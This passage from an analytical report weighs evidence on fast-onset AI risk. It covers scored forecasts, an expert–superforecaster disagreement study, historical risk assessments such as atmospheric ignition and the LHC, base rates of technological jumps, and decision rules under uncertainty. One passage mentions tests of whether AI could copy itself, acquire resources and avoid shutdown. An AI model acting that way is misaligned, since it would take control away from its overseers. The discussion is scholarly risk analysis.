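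An outsider who scored the whole scenario in April 2026 reached a similar conclusion. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Those 27 make up 51 per cent of all the predictions and 87 per cent of the 31 with a clear verdict. The untested predictions include the most important ones, because the scenario's intelligence explosion is set in 2027.

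After the February grading, the forecasters calculated that the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, not counting any speed-up from automated research before then. By April, faster progress on METR's measure had led Daniel Kokotajlo to move his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes partly answer the complaint that believers always postpone their dates. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on research speed to the evidence behind the dates, which gives critics more ways to check them.

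Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similar predictions in a 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. A scorecard of the same name, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of his claims. It found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. AI revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The scorecard also specifies what would change each verdict, which makes the claims harder to reinterpret later.

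Other forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that was partly meant to track whether the world was moving towards a scenario like *AI 2027*. Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could do that year already looked far too low by early March.

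Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that anyone can score. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicted that within a few years AI would become about 95 per cent reliable at many things it could rarely do at the time, but would not cause "seismic shifts" in the nature of particular fields. The first prediction looks right for programming, but the second looks doubtful for mathematics, where AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems by the summer of 2026. Superforecasters, who tend to be sceptical of AI catastrophe, have also underestimated AI in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

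People who warned of rapid progress forecast it somewhat too early on several measures, while many sceptics forecast it much too late on some of the most striking ones. This is a reason to take the first group more seriously about capabilities, but little reason to trust their view of catastrophe, which none of these results has tested.

### What would change people's minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to find out which near-term events would bring their views closer together. The worried group were experts in the field, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known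 by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

The participants found little that they expected to narrow the gap between the two groups. One of the best questions was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected one of their top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. Discussion did not move either group substantially towards the other.

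The two groups disagreed much less about whether AI could eventually be disastrous than about whether it would be disastrous this century. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried experts 40 per cent, to AI having severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The greater disagreement about this century makes evidence about speed especially valuable, although the sample was only 22 people, who answered before most of the measurements of automated research were made.

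The Institute has since surveyed a larger panel repeatedly. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had about nine months earlier. Both groups evidently can change their minds in response to events, but if they move in the same direction, the gap between them may stay just as wide.

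In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude that the dispute over whether digital general intelligence will transform society rests mostly on beliefs about history and technological change, not on technical facts. People disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress follows a steady long-term course. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worries partly to being "mildly depressed".

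Estimates of r and experiments on compute do bear on the shape of progress, so this may be too pessimistic about evidence. But Fisher and Severini's examples show how people can hold on to a belief about history despite almost any measurement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that every technology eventually levels off but another always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. If language models stopped improving, a sceptic would count it against an intelligence explosion, while someone who shared Kurzweil's view would wait for the next method. To make the disagreement testable, they would have to agree beforehand on how long a plateau must last to count against an explosion. The historian Henry Adams did give a date, predicting in 1909, from trends such as the growth of coal extraction, that the rate of technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025.

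## Past technologies whose dangers were judged before they could be tested

As with artificial intelligence, people had to judge the dangers of some earlier technologies before anyone could test them. During the Second World War, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In the 1970s, biologists asked whether genetically altered bacteria might start an epidemic. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole. Scientists could calculate much more in some of these cases than in others.

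### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Some collisions released far more energy than the proton carried, but most protons missed, so the experiments used much more energy than they produced. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the report in The Times, in which Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

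Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the talk in London. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of using neutrons instead of protons, though historians dispute exactly when he had the idea. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on.

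Whether such a chain reaction grows depends on how many neutrons from each fission cause another fission. If the average is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is 2, 80 rounds of doubling produce 2^80 (about 10^24) fissions, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, 80 rounds take less than a millionth of a second. The returns to research effort, r, have a similar threshold at 1, though a round of AI research takes far longer than a round of fission.

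Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on beryllium and on hypothetical clusters of neutrons, and the device it described would not have worked. A physicist would have had good reasons to dismiss it at the time. According to the historian Spencer Weart, only Szilard concentrated on the problem over the next five years.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium with neutrons, which supplied the missing piece of Leo Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction. Even then, Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility and, when pressed for a number, said 10 per cent. Rabi objected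 that 10 per cent is not remote. Within months, teams in Paris and New York found that uranium gives off more than two neutrons for each split nucleus. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the success of Szilard's idea to 2 December 1942, when Fermi ran the first working chain reaction.

Rutherford had good evidence against one way of releasing nuclear energy, but newspapers reported that he had ruled out all of them. He may have been more careful than the reports suggest, since in another version of his remark he spoke only of the means and knowledge available at the time. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a brief report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, left out any such limit.

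The historian John Jenkin, whose view *Advent calendar #23* summarises, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous dismissal did not express his real opinion, and it is an example of how motives can distort an expert's public reassurances as well as warnings.

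### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, the fire might spread around the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe described what followed. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely".

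Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a report. Its date is 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, but Bethe and Konopinski had done calculations before the test. The report treats the question as one of gains and losses:

1. A fire can spread only if reactions heat the air faster than the air loses energy.
2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react. The three physicists therefore assumed that they react about as often as their size allows, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most powerful likely one.
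3. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Physicists knew how to calculate this loss.
4. The losses divided by the gains give a safety factor. Above 1, the fire goes out.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Radiation in a fireball that large would also carry off extra energy as it collided with electrons. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which states that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

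The factor of 1.6 is less alarming than it looks because it came from assumptions that exaggerated the danger at each uncertain step. Still, the three physicists could not entirely exclude some more complicated way for the fire to keep burning, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not catch fire. At the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would.

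The story also includes a famous probability of doubtful origin. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, reports that Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was less than three in a million. Horgan reports the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. The energy balance is much better evidence than either number because other physicists could check each step.

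### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the danger.

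About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They could not calculate the risk as the physicists had done, because no theory predicted how an altered bacterium would behave in a human gut. Instead they ranked experiments by apparent danger and matched each rank with a level of containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, such as strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most work could resume under these conditions, but the participants advised against a few experiments altogether.

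In 1976 the American government turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and about three years later it began to relax them substantially. By then researchers had tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Genetic engineering has not caused an epidemic in the decades since.

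James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the alarm. But the voluntary pause lasted only about eight months, and the rules were loosened as evidence came in, so caution held research back only modestly. The method worked because biologists could contain the hazard, study it in small steps and stop. It left a large gap, however, because the participants at Asilomar mostly set aside deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme.

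### Particle colliders

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, critics suggested that it might produce microscopic black holes, "strangelets" (hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets), or a bubble of altered empty space that would expand and destroy everything. One critic sued in Hawaii to stop it.

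CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had already commissioned a review from outside experts, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*. They found no basis for any conceivable threat, and Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, reached the same conclusion. Both reviews relied on the fact that nature has been running the experiment for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, and some of these collisions are more energetic than the collider's. Ellis and colleagues estimated their number from the rate per square centimetre, the Earth's surface area and its age in seconds:

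(5 × 10^−14) × (5 × 10^18) × (1.4 × 10^17) ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 collisions

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have already exposed the Earth to the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Sun to about a billion, and both have survived.

Ellis and colleagues discuss a flaw in the comparison between cosmic rays and the collider. A cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, so any new particle it produces moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. They answer that most microscopic black holes would carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun however fast they started. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop uncharged ones,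 and these stars still exist.

Ellis and colleagues also expect any such black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation directly. The argument from the stars holds even if that theory is wrong. It works less well for the bubble of altered space, since nobody would survive to record one that had reached us. Four of the five authors worked at CERN, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but outsiders could check their arithmetic and astronomy. The dispute also led philosophers to ask how likely such safety arguments are to be mistaken. The collider has run since 2009 with no sign of the predicted dangers.

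### Warnings that failed

Some warnings from serious scientists have been wrong. In January 1991, during Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and others warned that if Kuwait's oil wells burned, smoke might rise into the stratosphere, spread over much of Asia and ruin harvests there. They compared this to 1816, when crops failed in Europe and North America after the eruption of the volcano Tambora.

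Iraqi troops did set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over parts of the Gulf turned black at midday and temperatures under the smoke fell by several degrees. But very little smoke reached the stratosphere, where it could have stayed for months or years, and the effect on the world's climate was negligible. British meteorologists who modelled the smoke that year had expected serious effects only in the region. Sagan later included his own prediction in a published list of his mistakes.

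The warning's clear weak point was its assumption about how high the smoke would rise. Aircraft could measure this within weeks, so people soon knew that the prediction had failed and why. A warning about AI would be easier to assess if its weakest step were stated as plainly.

Failures like this one support a general argument for ignoring new alarms. People have predicted disaster from one technology after another, and the disasters have not happened, so the latest prediction probably deserves no more attention than the others. The investor Sarah Guo made this argument at a conference in 2024, saying that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. A narrower version is that companies keep releasing AI models that someone has called dangerous, and no disaster follows.

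The historical evidence for the broad version is weak. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a telegraph worker in public. Both were fears of local harm, and the second was reasonable. Programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug before the date arrived, yet it is often cited as a false alarm.

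The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has answered the narrower version of the objection. His example is Fidel Castro, whose death people predicted for years before it happened. Each wrong prediction was a reason to doubt the person who made it, but hardly a reason to think Castro was immortal. Similarly, when a doctor raises the dose of an experimental drug step by step, some dose will be too high, and five safe doses do not show that the sixth is safe. Alexander accepts that failed predictions eventually count, and that if Castro had reached 150, it would have been time to consider that he might not die.

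Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will be the first dangerous one, with each equally likely.

| Safe generations so far | Chance that any of the rest is dangerous | Chance that the next one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% |

The false alarms reduce this person's belief that AI will ever be dangerous, as sceptics say they should. But their estimate of the danger from the next system more than triples, because fewer places remain where the threshold could be.

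Critics replied that Alexander had assumed that a threshold exists when he needed to prove it. The table shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that every generation carries the same independent chance of disaster, and that someone initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After n safe generations, the chance that the next one is disastrous is 1/(n + 2). This is 1 in 11 after nine safe generations, and it keeps falling with each further one. A safe record is reassuring when the thing being tested stays the same. Each generation of AI is more capable than the last, so Alexander's drug trial is the better comparison, but it does not show whether a dangerous level of capability is near.

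The narrow argument also relies on reading calls for caution as predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations. That threshold looks too low, since companies had already passed it without catastrophe, but someone can propose inspecting a model without predicting that it will cause a disaster.

### How often technologies jump

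We cannot use these cases to estimate how often warnings come true. People remember Rutherford's remark because events contradicted it so dramatically, and they have forgotten thousands of correct dismissals of impractical inventions. They remember the burning oil wells partly because Sagan was famous. Depending on which striking cases were collected, every warning could look prophetic or foolish.

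AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to answer more systematically the narrower question of how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its past trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measures jumps in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so it reached its new level 95 years early.

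*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve, or 32 per cent, had a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Ten events caused these larger jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives by weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

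Grace found large jumps more common than she had expected, at about 0.1 per cent per trend per year. Many came when slow progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way, and by then they were much faster than ships. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

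The size of a jump depends on the curve one expects the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s, and by that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not continue along that curve, and by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

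AI Impacts chose its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 32 per cent is at best a loose upper limit. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10 per cent. For technologies that do jump, he put the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1 per cent.

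On these figures, the chance that a given technology makes a large jump in a given decade is about 1 per cent (0.1 × (1 − 0.99^10)). For AI, Sempere raised the 10 per cent to 30 per cent and the 1 per cent a year to 2 per cent, which gives about 5.5 per cent for a decade, but he called this adjustment unprincipled. He also relied on his own reading of each technology's history, and someone less interested in jumps might have found fewer.

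Neither study gives a base rate for fast onset. One of the more extreme outcomes in Davidson and Houlden's forecasts is ten years' worth of AI progress in a single year. By AI Impacts' method, that is a nine-year jump, which is too small for the group to count. A change could therefore be far too fast for legislatures to respond to and still not appear in the group's statistics. Most of the jumps it did count, such as a record-breaking bridge or a superconductor that worked at a higher temperature, were harmless and gave nobody a reason to respond quickly. A better base rate would compare how long new technologies took to cause severe harm with how long institutions took to react, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

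A commenter on Sempere's analysis made a related objection, that progress can look smooth to the specialists who follow it and still shock everyone else. European and American shipbuilding improved gradually, but this did little to prepare Japan's rulers for the foreign warships that arrived in the 1850s.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that digital general intelligence is likely to be an exception to the low base rate, and finds none of them convincing. Like Hanson, AI Impacts points out that very few feedback loops ever come to dominate the world. It also doubts that the ease of copying software would cause a jump, because a new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse. This point about copying has become stronger since, as AI agents already do a good deal of research and the first expert-level system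 will probably replace agents not far behind it. It is less reassuring if those agents are improving very quickly.

### What AI has in common with these cases

Fast-onset risk resembles the earlier cases in several ways. Some of the warnings come from people who build the technology, as they did with atmospheric ignition and recombinant DNA. Much depends on whether a feedback process is above or below a threshold, as with Szilard's chain reaction. Competition between companies and countries now pushes AI forward, as fear of a German bomb pushed the Manhattan Project. The biologists of 1974 found it easier to pause because they were a small community with little money at stake.

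AI has had no natural test like the one cosmic rays provided for the collider, though human evolution may be the closest thing. In a short time by evolutionary standards, our ancestors went from unremarkable apes to controlling the fate of most other large animals. Some people take this as a sign that small gains in intelligence can bring enormous gains in power. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at, and that people may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Either way, human evolution is a single case that took millions of years, while the collider reviews could count 10^22 collisions.

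AI also lacks a settled theory from which anyone could calculate the danger. In 1946 physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but they knew the laws that govern hot gases and could put an upper limit on the reaction rate. Even under the most dangerous assumptions they could justify, they calculated that the reaction would die out. The growth equation for AI research does not allow a similar conclusion, because the plausible values of r lie on both sides of the threshold. The later premises lack even a disputed equation, because nobody can derive a system's aims from how its developers trained it, or the harm it would do from its score on a test.

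## Deciding about a danger that cannot be ruled in or out

Nobody can calculate the danger from AI the way physicists calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about it. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because AI development continues in the meantime. Some critics set the danger aside because there is no conclusive test for it. Those who take the danger seriously reply that this standard is meant for judging scientific knowledge, not for making decisions about safety.

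### The case against dismissal

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial in which the editors told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing. Price, a former director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, takes no position on how dangerous AI is. He objects that the editors dismissed the warnings of leading AI researchers without having comparable expertise.

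Price borrows part of his argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A hospital emergency room admits many people who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both places, the harm from each kind of mistake determines who has to prove what. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who raise it.

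His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of losing a shuttle of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended with the shuttle destroyed.

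Following Price's rule would have done little harm in that case. The engineers knew the part, could say how it might fail, and only wanted to wait for warmer weather. With AI, as Price acknowledges, there are major experts on both sides, and a long delay could do far more harm than a postponed launch.

Price's rule is a convincing guide to which dangers deserve attention, since investigating a danger takes few resources. It is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Someone who thinks that delaying AI would let millions of people die of curable diseases can also appeal to the harm a mistake could do, and reach the opposite conclusion. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. AI easily meets that threshold for attention, but making it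 a condition for building AI would amount to a ban, because nobody could prove that the risk was so low.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) defends a more careful version of the editorial's position. It accepts that people will eventually have to face the danger, but argues that scarce researchers should first work on more urgent harms. One reason it gave, in July 2025, was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. By August 2026, AI was completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Waiting until a danger is closer works only if someone is watching for it and can act in time.

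### Four decision rules

People who argue about catastrophic risk usually rely on one of four rules, often without saying which.

| Rule | When to act | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | When the harm prevented, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the cost of acting | A probability, the size of the loss and the effect of acting |
| Precaution | When a threat is serious, even if the science is uncertain | Some standard for how plausible the threat must be |
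| Avoiding the worst case | Whenever acting makes the worst possible outcome less bad | A list of possible outcomes, but no probabilities |
| "It cannot be excluded" | Unless someone can show that the harm is impossible | Only a description of the harm |

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Almost everyone can accept this, but it does not specify how much to spend. The strong version forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

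The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Building AI might cause a catastrophe, but refusing to build it might leave people without a cure for cancer or a defence against the next pandemic, and nobody can prove that either choice is safe. People overlook this, he argues, because they notice the risks of one option and ignore those of the other. The strong version therefore fails as a general rule. But Sunstein supports a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which people take special care to avoid the worst outcomes while still weighing the harms and lost benefits that such care may bring.

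A rule of avoiding the worst case has a similar problem. If AI could kill everyone, and so could a pandemic that AI would have stopped, then building AI and not building it have the same worst outcome, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. If only one option could kill everyone, the rule requires any sacrifice to avoid it, however unlikely that outcome is.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise reasoning from the worst outcome in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and they doubt that anyone can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible consequences and more to the conditions that would have to hold first, such as who controls the infrastructure and how institutions use AI. This advice is sensible because people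 can check such conditions, and it is compatible with taking the danger seriously. However, they searched for papers in September 2024, so the review does not cover later measurements of how much AI research is done by AI.

The fourth rule, which Marc Andreessen complained about, would prohibit every new technology if applied without limits. AI companies nonetheless follow a restricted version of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies were responding to a specific danger, and they still released the models.

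### A worked example of expected loss

Suppose a measure would reduce the danger from AI but delay its benefits. Counting only lives, the measure is worth taking if:

p × f × N > C

- p is the probability of a catastrophe without the measure.
- f is the fraction of that probability which the measure removes.
- N is the number of people the catastrophe would kill.
- C is the number of people who die because the benefits arrive later.

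About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. N is 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. For p, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives two medians: 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the worried experts. The table compares a one-year delay that removes a tenth of the danger with a three-day delay that removes a hundredth of it.

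| Measure | Lives lost by waiting (C) | Expected lives saved if p is 0.12% | Expected lives saved if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, f = 0.1 | 6 million | 960,000 | 160 million |
| Three-day delay, f = 0.01 | 49,000 | 96,000 | 16 million |

The sceptics should reject the one-year delay and the worried experts should support it, but both should accept the three-day delay. If a one-year delay removes a tenth of the danger, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.75 per cent. If it removed only a hundredth, the break-even probability would be 7.5 per cent. The effectiveness of a measure can therefore matter as much as the probability of catastrophe.

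The example leaves out a great deal. Counting future generations would make the loss from extinction far larger. But a delay by careful developers could let careless ones overtake them, which might make f negative. The benefits of AI might also be larger than the example assumes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet he concludes that companies must slow down because he thinks efforts to prevent risks are falling behind the growth in capabilities.

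### If nobody knows, will it be fine?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) rejects this kind of calculation because he doubts that anyone can supply the probabilities. He points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras foresaw what they would bring. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also warns that disaster can seem more likely the longer people argue about it, because destruction is easier to imagine than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

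Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, whose title refers to Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to reason that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander asks what better argument Cowen might have in mind, and considers three:

- *Things rarely kill everyone, so the starting estimate should be very low.* Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. No such ship has ever killed us, but none has ever come. For AI, one could count a hundred major inventions that did not wipe out humanity, or a dozen human-like species whose more intelligent successors replaced them. The first record suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 per cent.
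- *Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.* If someone lists a hundred things the aliens might want, extinction does not become a 1 per cent risk, because the items are not equally likely. Otherwise, anyone could make the Earth safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for the visit.
- *People should assume a danger is zero until someone proves it.* Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, and it did spread.

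Alexander based his own estimate of 33 per cent on long thought. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 per cent. This advice has the same weakness as counting outcomes, because complete ignorance does not support any particular number. Someone who asks only whether AI will kill everyone gets 50 per cent, while someone who lists extinction, great benefit and little change as equally likely gets 33 per cent.

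Alexander's criticism is fair to the passages he quotes, but it leaves out a better argument in Cowen's essay. Cowen thinks the stable world that most Americans have known is ending because of war and geopolitical rivalry as well as technology. He sees no safe option, so he asks whether people will at least get something in return for the upheaval. He expects AI to bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American power. He also expects a lot of disruption, does not promise that all will be well, and has funded work on aligning AI.

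This version avoids the fallacy, because uncertainty about every option gives no special reason to stop. But it conflicts with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, then Cowen cannot know that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, or that waiting would produce a worse, Chinese-led outcome. He also treats the choice mostly as whether to go ahead, although governments can influence how fast companies go ahead and with what safeguards.

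The printing press is a weak comparison for fast-onset risk in particular, because that risk concerns only the first months or years. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted the effects of printing over the next two centuries. But an engineer can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society, and fast-onset risk is closer to the engineer's problem.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

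Any calculated probability of disaster assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report provides only this number. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed:

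10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably generous. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

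- The theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which heats it from within.
- The model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

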